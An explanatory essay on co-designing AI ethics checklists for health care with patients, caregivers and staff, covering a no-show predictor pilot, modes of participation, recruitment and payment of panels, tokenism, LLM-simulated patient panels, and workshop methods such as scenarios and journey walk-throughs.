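# Designing AI ethics checklists with patients and caregivers, and whether this reveals hidden bias and workflow problems

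## What co-designing an AI ethics checklist means and what it is supposed to achieve

An ethics checklist for health AI lists questions or required actions for finding ethical problems in an AI system before or during its use. Co-designing one means writing it with the patients, clinicians and caregivers (relatives, friends and others who look after a patient unpaid) whom the system affects. They help decide what the checklist contains rather than only commenting on a finished draft. Advocates expect this to reveal problems that technical teams miss, especially hidden bias and workflow mismatches. Hidden bias is a systematic disadvantage to a group of patients that a system's average performance figures do not show. A workflow mismatch is a difference between how a tool's makers pictured care and what patients and staff actually do.

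### A no-show predictor, seen from four sides

In 2024 a large hospital trust in England's National Health Service (NHS) piloted software that predicts which patients will miss an appointment. Laverty, McCawley and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of how a predictive model pilot intervention addresses patient non-attendance*, studied the pilot using records, observation and interviews. The trust had bought the model off the shelf from an American supplier. The model turns details of the appointment and the patient's appointment history into a risk score between 0 and 1. Clerical staff phoned patients, starting with those who had high scores, to ask whether they were coming and whether they needed transport or an interpreter.

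An engineer would first look at how well such a score predicts no-shows, and these scores can predict well. *Estimated no-show rate from the electronic record strongly correlates with endoscopy no-show* (2026) reports this correlation for the score built into Epic, a widely used record system. *Bringing Precision to Pediatric Care* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.90 for children's telehealth appointments, which means the model gives a randomly chosen missed appointment a higher risk score than a randomly chosen kept one 90% of the time. Both papers propose using the predictions to double-book slots.

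A patient would notice what the appointment history leaves out. In the English pilot, patients often told the caller that they had already tried and failed to cancel by phone or email. A Danish patient in *Absent or not invited?* (2026) described receiving a message at four in the afternoon for an appointment at eight the next morning, with no location, which the hospital then called a no-show. Failures like these can be recorded as the patient's own, and the model learns from those records.

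A caregiver would notice that someone at home needs looking after. In *Identifying barriers to outpatient appointment attendance in patient groups at risk*, a study at a London trust, Sung, O'Driscoll and colleagues (2024) heard from a patient's daughter who could not go to an appointment because she was with her mother and needed someone to sit with her. A model built on appointment details and past attendance would have no data on this reason.

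A nurse, or whoever in the clinic has to act on the score, would notice the phone calls involved. In the English pilot, clerks and medical secretaries made these calls, and many did not know how to book an interpreter or transport. Some openly avoided patients who did not speak English. The observers also noted staff who seemed to skip names that were not obviously British. So the offer of help may well have missed the people who most needed it, which would make this workflow mismatch a source of bias as well.

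All four could still overlook unequal effects on different groups of patients. *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022) explains that when a clinic uses accurate no-show predictions to double-book, the most efficient schedule puts the patients least likely to come into the double-booked slots or the slots right after them, where waits are longest. In the American data, these were disproportionately Black patients. Removing postcode, employment and similar features still left a 10% gap in average waiting time, because a patient's past no-shows also correlate with race. The English trust's supplier had similarly removed sex and ethnicity from its model. The trust used the model's scores to place calls, not to double-book. The evaluation did not test the model's accuracy, so it is unknown whether its errors fall unevenly across groups, and no single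 patient in a waiting room could tell.

### How much the participants decide

*A novel framework for operationalising patient and public involvement* (2025) cites the UK Health Research Authority's definition of such involvement as research done with or by members of the public, not to, for or about them. Answering interview questions as a research subject does not count. The English pilot had involvement in this sense: members of the public helped to set the evaluation's priorities and interview topics, and two of them attended monthly meetings. But they advised on the study of the tool, and Laverty and colleagues say the trust chose the model itself for convenience. *Targeting everyday decision makers in research* (2025), which counts a product for missed appointments among the AI tools in NHS use, says that design in isolation from patients is common.

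Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, describe co-design as creative cooperation between designers and the people affected, throughout the design process. They also found that AI researchers used "participatory" for almost anything, so they set out four modes of participation, ordered by how much participants get to decide.

At the low end, a team *consults* people, which means it asks for their preferences and then decides what to do with them. The focus groups in *Parents' Perspectives on the Use and Development of Predictive AI in Neonatology* (2026) consulted parents whose babies had been in intensive or special care. The parents wanted more certainty from AI predictions and feared false hope, and the researchers recorded these views. A team *includes* people when it has them deliberate over options that someone else drew up. The diabetes-prediction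 project in *Principles and Practices of Community Engagement in AI for Population Health* (2025) comes close to this. Its researchers drew engagement strategies from six papers and used them to plan a 90-minute workshop.

When a team *collaborates*, participants help create the candidate designs, as 11 people with heart failure did for a risk-prediction tool in Arbelaez Ossa, Boonstra and colleagues' *Strategic Patient Involvement in Medical AI Co-Design* (2026). At the far end, participants *own* the work and decide both the procedure and the outcome. Ostherr and colleagues' *Patient Participation in AI for Health Curriculum* (2025) describes how The Light Collective, an American group of patient advocates, brought together a cohort of 12 who met every two weeks from December 2023 to June 2024 and wrote a statement of seven AI rights for patients. They owned the document, but this did not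 give them control of any hospital's or developer's AI system.

Delgado and colleagues do not treat ownership as the right goal for every project. They also ask why a team wants participation, who takes part, in what form, and which decisions participants can influence, and a project can score high on one of these and low on another. The last question matters most for a checklist. All 80 projects in their survey let participants shape the user interface, but only eight let them influence things like the model's features, objective or decision thresholds, and none let them rule out AI altogether. Someone judging a co-designed checklist can similarly ask whether patients could have added a question that would stop the tool if the answer was unsatisfactory.

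### Three products that people confuse

"Patients helped with the ethics of this AI" can describe three quite different things.

The first is a checklist written with patients, and *What patients and caregivers want to know when consenting* comes close to one. The researchers interviewed 40 adolescent patients and their caregivers about software that infers mood and behaviour from continuously collected data, and turned the answers into a checklist of questions. Clinical usefulness was the most prominent theme, ahead of accuracy and privacy. But deriving a checklist from interviews is consultation on Delgado's range, unless the families also had a say over the items.

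Experts also write checklists and guidelines that tell developers to consult patients. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues cite the FUTURE-AI guideline and World Health Organization guidance as calling for the involvement of affected people. A developer can meet such a requirement with one focus group, and the requirement doesn't show that patients wrote any of the guideline or checklist. Often only the methods section explains where the items came from. *Generative artificial intelligence and ethical considerations in health care* describes selecting established principles from a literature review for the TREGAI checklist. The Coalition for Health AI, an American body, kept the considerations that at least half of its survey respondents rated "Extremely Important" or that a second round of discussion raised to that level (CHAI, 2024). The items selected under this rule depend heavily on who answered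 the survey.

Patients can also help design an AI tool itself, which may not involve a checklist. *Who Is in the Room?* (De Masi, Manzano and colleagues, 2026) cites a tool for children's emergency departments that designers developed with parents and triage nurses. That work suggested that involving families can increase parents' sense of control.

Evidence about one of these products does not necessarily apply to another. If patients improve the screen of a heart-failure tool, that is no reason to think that a checklist they wrote would catch a biased sepsis model. Somebody else also has to apply the checklist later, either a hospital committee or a patient panel (a standing group of trained patients and caregivers, like the one at Stanford). *Training Bioethics Professionals in AI Ethics* (2025) describes the familiar dispute about that step, which is that a list helps reviewers to cover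 everything but can also reduce ethics to ticking boxes. Aucouturier and Grinbaum (2025), in *Adressing the Value of Checklists in AI Ethics Training*, answer that a checklist gives structure to ethical reflection and does not replace it. That is a reasonable defence of checklists that are used well, but it does not solve the problem of those used badly.

### The claim, and four questions to put to it

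Delgado and colleagues separate two motives for participation. The normative motive is that people affected by a system ought to have a say in it, an argument that holds even if participants find no faults. The instrumental motive is the expectation that participation leads to a better result, and only this one can be tested by looking at what participants find.

Many supporters of co-design justify it by the results they expect. The European Patients' Forum, in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2023), expects inclusive development to improve users' experience, avoid discriminatory outcomes and build trust. Banerjee (2024), in *Building Trustworthy AI*, argues for co-design on grounds of usefulness and trust. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) cites studies suggesting that frontline users can uncover risks that developers do not see, and adds that most participatory efforts remain limited in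 scope. Much of this is argument or evidence of demand. In the Forum's survey of 146 patient organisations, 82% of respondents wanted patients and professionals to have a substantial role in AI development, but this does not show what they would find in that role. Trust is also poor evidence that co-design has uncovered bias, since patients can come to trust a tool that is biased against them.

The claim that co-design reveals hidden problems is easier to judge in pieces:

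1. Did participants raise the problem?
2. Would the team otherwise have missed it, or found it later?
3. Was it real?
4. Did the design change?

In the English pilot, patients reported the failed cancellations by phone, but only after the tool was already running. Laverty and colleagues judge that the operational gaps would not have shown up in the numbers alone. That is reasonable, but researchers found those gaps by watching clerks at work, without any co-design. The Danish and London teams found similar problems through ordinary interviews. Co-design therefore has to reveal more than a modest interview study would, which is harder than revealing more than the numbers alone.

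The problem was probably real, but the published evidence consists of patients' statements and accounts such as a staff member's guess that a receptionist had not passed on a message. Matching cancellation emails against recorded no-shows could show how often it happened. Laverty and colleagues report no changes to the model itself, but the trust added training, built a calculator for the staff time required, and let services opt in. It also kept paying for the algorithm.

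A changed design may not leave patients better off, so any benefit to them needs its own evidence. Three of the nine services in the pilot's first phase had significantly fewer missed appointments, but all three were also taking other measures to reduce them at the same time.

### How often anyone does this

Two figures turn up again and again in writing on this subject, and both have drifted from their origins.

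*Community-engaged artificial intelligence research* (Loftus, Balch and colleagues, 2024) reports that fewer than 0.2% of 10,880 articles on health AI described community engagement. Loftus and colleagues searched three medical databases up to 18 January 2023, screened 45 articles and kept 21. They estimated the total of 10,880 from a second, wider search for health AI of any kind, which returned 20,791 records, by assuming that it contained duplicates at the same rate as the first search.

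The 21 articles are a poor guide to patients' influence. "Community" here means settings outside academic hospitals, and an article qualified if its data came from there. One of them analysed 158,714 Twitter posts by American state Medicaid agencies and insurers. Only one involved community stakeholders in the design, for a model that detects likely child abuse from medical records, and those stakeholders were paediatricians and child protection staff. The search also required the word "community" or "rural" together with a form of "engage" or "involve", so it would easily miss a tool that a teaching hospital "co-designed with patients". The 0.2% figure therefore includes articles without patient involvement and may omit others that had it. Columbia University's *Dr. Nabila El-Bassel* (2026) turns this figure into a claim that "over 99%" of health innovations are created without consulting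 the people most affected, which the figure does not support.

The other figure, repeated by Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues, is that 85% of participatory AI projects engage people only once, but a defensible range is 71% to 78%. The 85% comes from Delgado and colleagues' survey of 80 research papers, where it is the share of projects (68 of 80) that elicited preferences or values through methods such as surveys, interviews and role-play. Of those 68, 57 engaged people only once, which is 71% of all 80. Separately, 18 of the 80 papers described engaging the same participants more than once, which leaves 78% that did not. The papers cover education, public services and content moderation as well as health, all date from 2023 or earlier, and all presented their methods as participatory.

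Other counts are similar. *Mapping and Summarizing the Research on AI Systems* (2025) covers 86 studies of AI for taking medical histories and sorting patients by urgency, and found one that reflected patients' perspectives, through usability ratings. De Masi and colleagues cite a review that screened 819 articles and found nine that made meaningful use of value-sensitive design, a method for building the values of affected people into technology. Outside health, *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025) applied Delgado's four modes to 59 works and again found that consultation was the most common, with 21, though collaboration was close, with 17. These counts cover only published research, so they can miss products that hospitals buy ready-made, as the English trust did, and use with patients.

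## Choosing and preparing the participants

### Whom to recruit

Patients, caregivers and staff notice different problems with missed appointments. Someone designing a checklist for a no-show predictor should therefore recruit people from each point where the tool affects care: patients who have missed appointments, the relatives who would have brought them, and the staff who make the calls. An open invitation is unlikely to produce that mix. In *Amplifying missing voices in healthcare research*, Steele, Strachan and colleagues (2026) complain that patient panels are often dominated by "frequent flyers", articulate people from majority groups who have time to attend.

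AI-Multiply, a British project that applies AI to the health records of people with several long-term conditions, recruited participants in two ways. *Public and Patient Involvement in Artificial Intelligence and Big Data Healthcare Research* (Thompson, Bartle and colleagues, 2025) describes how the project's Newcastle team found 30 people from across the UK through existing networks. Most had already been involved in research, which presumably made it easier to start, but the team collected no formal demographic data and can't say how representative the group was. In East London, the charity Social Action for Health recruited 22 people from its own community projects. The charity works with people affected by health inequalities, including some with limited English.

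Thompson and colleagues evaluated only the Newcastle group, so their results don't show whether the two groups raised different problems. If bias is the main worry, I expect the charity's route to be worth the extra time and the interpreters' fees.

### People affected without being the patient

Some hospitals now record voice and video while staff resuscitate a child, and feed the recordings to AI systems that document the procedure or assess the team. The recordings also capture the parents' distress and the clinicians' decisions. In a position paper based on existing research, De Masi and colleagues argue that designers have largely left out the children, parents and clinicians.

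Participants' interests differ. Some parents find live video reassuring, while others may find it traumatic. In one survey that De Masi and colleagues cite, about half of physicians opposed recording clinical encounters, many for fear of lawsuits. Clinicians also know how being on camera changes their behavior, which parents can't know. One study of hand hygiene counted 3.75 events an hour when staff knew that someone was watching and 1.48 when nobody was. Similarly, a model trained on recordings may learn how staff behave when they know they're being recorded.

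A child's interests may only become clear years later. De Masi and colleagues imagine a three-year-old who discovers at eighteen that footage of their resuscitation helped train commercial AI. They want the bodies that govern such systems to include parents, specialists in paediatric ethics and, where appropriate, young people. They also want clinicians to control the footage by default, with a separate way for families to see it. A panel made up only of parents might well have left out the clinicians' control, and one made up only of clinicians might well have left out the families' access.

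Parents can't help with design during an emergency, so a team has to recruit parents who have been through one before and allow for the distress that discussing it may cause them.

### What caregivers know, and when they speak for someone else

Caregivers see the patient between appointments. They often know which medicines the patient really takes, and they know what a tool would require of the household. For example, the caregiver has to get up if a home monitor sends an alert at three in the morning.

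In dementia, caregivers may also know more than the patient about the illness. Kaur (2025), in *Exploring Caregivers’ Perspectives on Dementia Diagnostic Pathways*, reports early findings on their role in diagnosis, which can include describing the extent of the symptoms and giving the patient's history. The caregivers in the study liked the prospect of earlier detection by AI but worried about its reliability.

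A caregiver may have to speak for a baby or someone with advanced dementia. *Artificial intelligence in dementia care* (2026) notes that cognitive decline can affect consent and agency and make people more dependent on others. But a diagnosis alone doesn't determine whether someone can take part. Bioethics Today's *AI Use in Dementia Care Requires Engagement with Patient and Caregiver Perspectives* (2026) recommends involving people with dementia, independently or with a caregiver's support, and cites evidence that designers increasingly include people at moderate and later stages. So a team should first try shorter sessions, pictures or a familiar companion, and have the caregiver speak for the person only if these fail.

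The reason for this order is that patients and caregivers can want different things. The same editorial discusses a care home that introduced a location-tracking system, apparently without consulting either residents or caregivers, and urges teams to look for tension between the two groups' values. A worried daughter has good reason to want her father tracked, but he may have equally good reason to want to go for a walk without anyone knowing. If she fills the only seat, the checklist will probably cover the tracker's accuracy but may omit whether he can switch it off.

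Some precautions take little effort. The team can give patients and caregivers separate seats and hold part of the discussion with each group alone. It can ask a caregiver both "What do you want?" and "What would he say?" and record the answers as different kinds of evidence. If the answers conflict, the team should keep both, since averaging them would hide a disagreement that the checklist should address.

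### How many people

Suppose a group makes up a share *p* of patients and a team draws *n* panel members at random. Each member has a 1 − *p* chance of coming from outside the group, so the chance that the panel includes at least one person from the group is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table shows this chance for hypothetical panels when the group makes up 5% of patients.

| Panel members | Chance of at least one from the group | Chance of at least two |
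|---|---|---|
| 8 | 34% | 6% |
| 14 | 51% | 15% |
| 30 | 79% | 45% |
| 59 | 95% | 80% |
| 93 | 99% | 95% |

The chance is thus only slightly above 50% with a panel of 14, and it takes 59 members to reach 95%. In a one-hour meeting, 59 people would have about a minute each to speak.

In practice, recruitment usually reaches the group less well than random selection would. If people from the group are half as likely as others to accept an invitation, the chance that a panel of 14 includes any of them falls to about 30%. Reserving three of the 14 seats for the group, and recruiting for them through an organisation that its members trust, avoids leaving their inclusion to chance and still gives everyone time to speak.

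Three seats for a group are better than one because its members have different experiences. If 30% of them have run into a particular problem, there is a 30% chance that a single member knows it at first hand, and a 66% chance that at least one of three does. A lone member also can't easily tell which of their experiences others share. Donia and Shaw (2021), in *Co-design and Ethical Artificial Intelligence for Health*, criticise bringing in an "average" member of a community, since this can reduce the group to a stereotype. Even three members can't show how common a problem is, which takes data on many more patients.

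### A standing panel or single workshops

A standing panel gives people time to learn. The AIDE project's *Patient and Public Involvement Panel* page describes panels in the UK and Japan that take part in all stages of its research on healthcare AI. Their members draw on their own experience or that of people they support. In AI-Multiply, two experienced contributors took turns attending the data engineers' meetings. The researchers had at first been wary of opening these meetings to the public. The team later invited both contributors to comment on papers, co-author outputs and help shape grant applications.

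But panels lose members over time, as AI-Multiply's 30-member panel did, and at times as few as eight people answered its surveys. Members who stay for years may also come to see things the way staff do.

A single workshop requires less commitment, so it can include people who would never join a committee. *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice* drew on 17 public collaborators, who each attended one of three online focus groups, and two members of the public helped analyse the transcripts. But most participants in a single workshop have no later meeting where they can ask what happened to their suggestions. Bioethics Today's editorial criticises how often people with dementia are involved only through such one-off sessions.

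A hospital that reviews many tools probably needs both a small standing panel to look after the checklist and a workshop with the people each new tool affects, because no panel of 14 will include people who have lived with every condition. AI-Multiply also started broadly, engaging 42 people with experience of long-term conditions before the main project began, according to *Targeting everyday decision makers in research*.

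### Training and payment

Many patients and caregivers feel unprepared to contribute to AI projects, according to AMS Healthcare's *Co-designing an educational framework to foster meaningful patient and caregiver engagement*. AI-Multiply therefore began with workshops on AI and data science. One contributor who knew very little about AI was grateful for them, but another still held back because other members knew more.

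A couple of hours on the particular tool is probably better than a longer course, which excludes people who can't spare the time and may teach participants to think like the developers whose blind spots they are there to notice. Participants need to know what the tool predicts, which records it uses, who acts on the prediction, and what happens to someone when the prediction is wrong. Researchers also need practice presenting their work to contributors. AI-Multiply gave its junior staff a one-hour session for this every two weeks.

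Participants should be paid for training because it takes up their time. PIRU's *Payment, recognition and reward policy* (2026), which applies to a British research unit, offers £27.50 an hour for training and £35 an hour for panel meetings and reviewing documents. At those rates, two hours of training and six two-hour meetings would cost £6,650 for a panel of 14 and £28,025 for a panel of 59.

Other British funders set comparable rates. Under its *Guidance on payment for public partners*, the Medical Research Council pays £27.50 an hour for short tasks and £165 for a full day with preparation, plus £5 towards internet costs for each online meeting. The National Institute for Health and Care Research raised its rates by 10% in December 2025, and they now range from £13.80 to £495 depending on the task, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *NIHR increases payment rates for public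 involvement in research*.

Payment makes it possible for people on low incomes to take part, but it can cause trouble for those on state benefits. The MRC warns that they should report paid or voluntary activity to the benefits office and may need permission for paid work. A team should raise this before anyone signs up and offer to write any letter they need. Caregivers may need other help, such as someone to sit with the patient during a workshop.

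### Which decisions to hand over

The easiest option is to let participants advise and leave decisions to the hospital, which has to answer for the tools it uses and may have information the panel hasn't seen. But a team can ignore advice. In AI-Multiply, contributors wanted the AI to predict quality of life, periods of wellness and independence, among other things. The records contained none of these, so the researchers used what was recorded, such as hospital readmissions and deaths. In one part of the project, the team developed a traffic-light system to show which suggestions were feasible. This was honest, but it also meant that the team kept only the patient priorities that the existing data could support.

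Checklist authors can include a question such as "Has anyone measured how this tool affects patients' independence?" even if no such data exists, and reviewers learn something from the answer "no". This is a good reason to let participants decide which questions to include and how to word them. Doing so requires little from the hospital and uses the knowledge it recruited them for.

The power to stop a tool is the hardest to give away. It would be the best protection against a hospital that collects objections and carries on regardless, but it would also let 14 people block something that would help thousands of patients who have no seat on the panel. A workable compromise is for the hospital to keep the final decision but answer every unsatisfactory item in writing. An AI-Multiply contributor asked for something similar, an explanation whenever the researchers did not take up a suggestion.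 Participants should know what powers they will have before they agree to join.

### The charge that participation is for show

A developer gains something from participation whatever the participants think, because it can announce that patients took part. Donia and Shaw write that co-design lends legitimacy to health AI, and they doubt that it always should. They also warn that powerful organisations may use patients to advance goals set in advance. Their paper describes five beliefs about co-design as myths:

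1. *Better involvement produces better designs.* Patients and designers both see only part of the system. A panel might improve an app without ever considering that insurers, employers and advertisers may want its data.
2. *Good co-design frees patients to shape the result.* Money, professional norms and the technology limit what designers themselves can do. In one rehabilitation tool, the algorithm's capabilities, and not only the physiotherapists, determined how it assessed patients' movements.
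3. *Including a group protects it from harm.* Inclusion does nothing about bad housing, insecure work or racism, and a technological fix can distract from them.
4. *Co-design is ethical in itself.* Patients can have a real say in a tool that still does harm, especially if someone later modifies it or puts it to another use.
5. *Every problem is a design problem.* Sometimes the right decision is to build nothing.

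The fourth point is hard to dispute, since a developer can change an AI system after the panel has finished its work. The evidence for the other points is weaker. Donia and Shaw offer a conceptual review and do not compare co-designed tools with others, so they do not demonstrate their claim that inclusion rarely addresses the causes of marginalisation.

Their criticisms also apply more to designing a single product than to writing a checklist, because participants can add questions about who else receives the data, what happens if the tool changes, and whether the hospital needs the tool at all. The criticism about legitimacy, though, applies even more strongly to checklists, because saying that a tool passed the patients' own checklist is better advertising than citing a focus group.

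People who run such processes mostly accept that the danger is real and blame poor practice for it. Lammons, Wallis and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Lived Experience?*, link tokenism to mandates, which lead teams to involve patients mainly to satisfy a requirement. Thompson and colleagues found that most of their contributors' complaints had little to do with AI. There was too little time, and researchers did not always tell contributors what had become of their suggestions. Thompson and colleagues recommend the kind of experienced, persistent leadership that got contributors into the data engineers' meetings. In some projects, participants have changed the goals. *Using Arts‐Based Methods to Involve People Living in Tower Hamlets* cites a project on severe mental illness that turned towards explainable AI because of its contributors.

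I find this only half convincing as a reply to Donia and Shaw. Thompson and colleagues relied on the project's own logs and surveys, and they leave open whether involvement improved the impact of the research. Their account of the missing quality-of-life data supports the second point on the list, because willing researchers still could not do what patients asked. An outsider can at least check a panel's record, and a panel that has met for years without changing or delaying anything is probably there for show.

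### Chatbots in the patients' seats

Because recruitment is slow and expensive, some researchers now simulate the patients. Steele and colleagues built Panelyze, which uses large language models to generate a panel of invented people. The software gives the models census figures and regenerates the panel until its make-up is within 10% of those figures. Researchers can then edit each persona's characteristics and backstory. The models read the research proposal and write a discussion of 3,000 to 5,000 words among the personas, and another model scores the proposal from 0 to 100 against the UK's standards for public involvement.

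Steele and colleagues tried a simulated panel on a proposed ten-year heart trial. Its output included concerns that clinic visits could cost people wages, that some patients lack internet access, and that "clopidogrel" is a less familiar name than "aspirin". These points are sensible, but an experienced trial manager could have listed them too. Steele and colleagues insist that the software should supplement human panels, not replace them. They say early comparisons showed significant agreement between simulated and real contributors, though each group covered topics the other missed, but they published results for only this proposal.

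Lammons and colleagues (three involvement professionals and a member of the public) replied in September 2026. They object that chatbots can state errors confidently and reproduce stereotypes about the groups they are meant to represent. They also argue that simulation takes away the conversations through which researchers learn, and call it "an elaborate and compelling route back to tokenism". They welcome AI for translation and captions, which help real people take part. In their checklist, they tell researchers to ask at least one person who could speak on a question from experience, if such a person exists.

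In *Large Language Models' Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) recruited 99 people online, who each read three of four hospital discharge summaries and answered ten questions about each. Four models answered the same questions while playing people who differed in education, sex and experience of healthcare. The models did better on factual questions than on questions about how clear or difficult the text seemed. On a five-step scale, Claude Sonnet 4.5's most common answer to these clarity and difficulty questions was on average 1.63 steps from that of less educated readers, but only 0.75 steps from that of more educated readers. The models also chose "I don't know" too rarely. This is a serious fault when designing a checklist, because patients are there partly to report confusion.

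Ma and colleagues also report that all four models matched better-educated readers more closely on factual questions, but this result is fragile. It holds for the most common answer, and for two of the models the difference is about one question in 32. When they compared the full spread of answers, the same two models were slightly closer to the less educated readers.

In the other experiment, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, real people and simulated patients consulted a chatbot about medical scenarios and then chose what to do. The simulated patients did better on average, and their scores only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard. A team that tested its tool on the simulated patients would have overestimated its safety.

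Newer models may imitate patients better than the ones in these experiments. This would weaken the objection about accuracy, but the people the tool affects would still have no say in it. A simulated panel is a reasonable way to rehearse a workshop or to find jargon in a draft before patients see it. It shouldn't count towards the number of participants, and nobody should record its output as something patients said.

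## Running sessions that bring out problems

Facilitators have six main ways of getting patients, caregivers and staff to raise concerns about an AI tool. They can explain the tool and let people discuss it, tell a story in which someone uses it, walk through a patient's care step by step, have people swap roles, play a game, or ask them to design the tool they would want. Each method tends to bring out a different kind of concern, and one session can combine several methods.

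### Explaining the tool, then talking about it

The simplest session starts with a plain description of the tool. If the tool predicts missed appointments, the facilitator might say, "The software looks at how often you've missed appointments and gives you a score. Staff ring the people with high scores. Sometimes the score is wrong, and someone who needed a call doesn't get one." The group then discusses what could go wrong, for whom, and how anyone would notice. Stanford holds focus groups as part of its reviews of hospital AI.

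This format reliably brings out worries about privacy, accuracy, consent and the loss of human contact. *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Foresman, Biro and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour workshop on AI in diagnosis with 17 patients and relatives. The workshop's themes were validation, usability, transparency, opportunities and privacy. Foresman and colleagues say the concerns common to all their examples match earlier research, so someone writing a checklist could have found most of these themes in published studies.

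Discussion drifts towards AI in general because few people know the tool, while everyone has an opinion about AI. The facilitator can keep asking "Where in this tool would that happen?" and set aside any worry that nobody can connect to a specific part of the tool.

The explanation can also influence which concerns people raise. Goirand, Austin and Clay-Williams (2023), in *Mapping the flow of knowledge as guidance for ethics implementation*, studied an app for monitoring COVID-19 patients at home. They sent participants a seven-minute video beforehand that described the app, explained AI and its limitations, and set out the Australian government's ethics guidelines. This is a reasonable way to prepare people, but those who have just heard a list of principles will probably sort their concerns by those principles. A facilitator can avoid this by having everyone write down their concerns before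 showing them any principles.

A third problem is that some people dominate the discussion. Goirand and colleagues measured this in three online groups, with 25 patients, clinicians and technologists in total, by timing how long each person spoke. The longest speaker in each group took between 22% and 33% of the talking time, and all three rated their own knowledge of AI at 6 or 7 out of 7. In the third group, a data scientist spoke for 17 of the 52 minutes, and nine other people shared the rest. The quietest member of the first group later said she felt she had less to contribute as the discussion became specialised, and wondered whether she was the right person to be there.

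Timing how long each person spoke would have revealed the imbalance, but a satisfaction form would not have, because 20 of the 21 people who answered the exit polls said they felt heard.

Technologists still belong in the sessions, because participants valued what they learned from them. The data scientist compared his job to a blender, whose output is only as good as the vegetables that go into it, and a clinician said she better understood how AI is trained afterwards. A developer could answer questions for 15 minutes and then leave, or stay and speak only when asked.

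Another remedy is to talk to people alone first. *Bringing clarity and transparency to the consultative process* (2024), an earlier study of the app by the same team, began with individual interviews of 18 people, 12 of whom then joined groups. A technologist in that study worried that patients might exaggerate their symptoms in the app to get care sooner, which is the kind of workflow mismatch that technical teams supposedly miss.

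### Scenarios and storyboards

A scenario is a short story about someone who encounters the tool, and a storyboard tells the story in pictures, one for each step. Because a story has a time and a place, people can object to a particular moment in it.

Foresman and colleagues used five scenarios. A facilitator took about a minute to describe each one to a group of two to four people, asked how comfortable they were with it on a scale from 1 to 5, and then asked about benefits, concerns and what they would need to know. In one scenario, a doctor asks permission just before a check-up to let an AI app listen and write the notes. Participants strongly preferred to hear about the app before the visit, so they had time to think. One wanted to read the notes before they went into the record and asked when that would happen. A checklist can include both points as questions: "When does the patient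 first hear about the note-taking app?" and "Can the patient correct the note before it's filed?"

The comfort scores are harder to use. They averaged 4.24 for the note-taking app, 4.00 for software that checks scans, 3.94 for a system that suggests HIV tests, 3.68 for a chatbot that comments on medical records, and 1.68 for a "virtual human" that tells a patient by video that they have diabetes. Foresman and colleagues conclude that comfort fell sharply as human interaction decreased. But there were only 17 people, and the first four averages are within 0.56 points of each other, so this conclusion depends mainly on the virtual human. That scenario combined an artificial face, a new diagnosis and an absent doctor, and the score can't show which of these made people uncomfortable. Repeating the scenario with the doctor in the room would have helped to separate these factors.

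Scenarios also tend to show the tool working. In the scan scenario, the AI finds a herniated disc that the radiologist missed, and the radiologist then confirms it. A patient who hears this has little reason to ask what happens when the software is wrong. One participant still worried about which populations the developers had chosen, because "what may look normal for some people could be different for others". Afterwards, some participants asked for more complex cases and more discussion of bias.

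Every scenario should have a second version in which the tool fails. In the second version of the scan story, the AI finds nothing either, and the reassured radiologist sends the patient home in pain. For the no-show predictor, the storyboard could show a woman emailing to cancel. Nobody reads the email, her score goes up, and a clerk skips her name because he doesn't know how to book an interpreter. The facilitator then asks at which frame someone could have put things right.

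### Walking through a patient's journey

In a journey walk-through, the group draws everything that happens to a patient, from the first letter or symptom to the last follow-up, including what happens at home. At each step, the facilitator asks who acts, what information they need, who gives it to them, and what happens if they don't get it. Participants then mark where their own care differed from the drawing. Of the six methods, this is the best for finding people and handovers that the developers forgot.

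Goirand and colleagues ran a version of it with their fictitious COVID-19 app, which combined functions from real apps. Patients would enter vital signs and answer questions, and the app would advise their family doctors and track clusters of infection for health agencies. Participants started from a diagram of the doctor, the patient and the app, and added the information that passes between them. They also answered questions about who should benefit, who should decide, and who should be able to opt out.

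Participants soon added hospitals to the diagram, because in remote parts of Australia the hospital and the family doctor can be the same place. They also added the media, which influence whether people trust such an app, and the internet services it needs to run. They asked what would happen to people who couldn't or wouldn't use the app, and whether refusing might affect their ability to work, a question that probably wouldn't have come up in a discussion of the app's accuracy.

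The starting diagram matters, though. Goirand and colleagues put the app in the middle, but the first group wanted the patient there, so the researchers redrew it for the next session. The second group, which included more technologists than clinicians, saw the data as the centre. Because each group built on the diagram it inherited, nobody can tell what the later groups would have drawn on a blank sheet. A team with time for several groups should give each one a blank sheet and compare the results.

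A walk-through can also follow only the route that the hospital intended. If it begins with opening the letter, it leaves out patients who never received one, so the facilitator should ask whose experience was different, for example, "Has anyone here not got this far?"

### Swapping roles

In a role exchange, patients make the decisions that a developer or manager would normally make, and developers act as patients. Patients could get a list of 40 people with no-show scores and decide whom to call when staff have time for only 15 calls. This reveals value conflicts because patients have to choose who goes without a call. Developers could try to cancel an appointment through the hospital's real phone line, which reveals workflow mismatches. Finding such mismatches was one use of role-play in the design of P&P Care.

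Participants asked to speak for a group may imagine its views rather than draw on experience. *Welzijn.AI* (van Dijk, Lefebvre and Spruit, 2025) describes a Dutch voice chatbot that asks older people about their mobility, self-care, daily activities, pain and mood, and turns the answers into scores. In one of the three evaluations, four people each spoke for a group, and no older person took part. A geriatrics specialist represented professional carers and a computer scientist represented developers. The two "informal caregivers" were a representative of the Dutch caregivers' association and a robotics student.

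The participants wrote stories about the chatbot, then each divided 100 imaginary dollars among the stories. The geriatrics specialist wrote the winning story, about a woman who comes home from a walk and sits in front of the stairs for an hour because she doesn't dare to climb them. The system detects that she is late and alerts someone. The participants then identified values in the story, such as autonomy and privacy, listed what the chatbot would need in order to respect them, and divided money among those requirements.

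Imaginary money is useful because it forces people to rank things when they would otherwise call all of them important. The computer scientist gave nothing to an on-off button, a sturdy portable design, or agreements about who can see the data, and cared more about safe storage and periodically asking for consent. At least one other participant gave much more to each of the three items the computer scientist left unfunded. This suggests that a developer can undervalue even a feature as concrete as an off switch, but it is the opinion of one computer scientist, and some of the money on the caregivers' side came from a robotics student.

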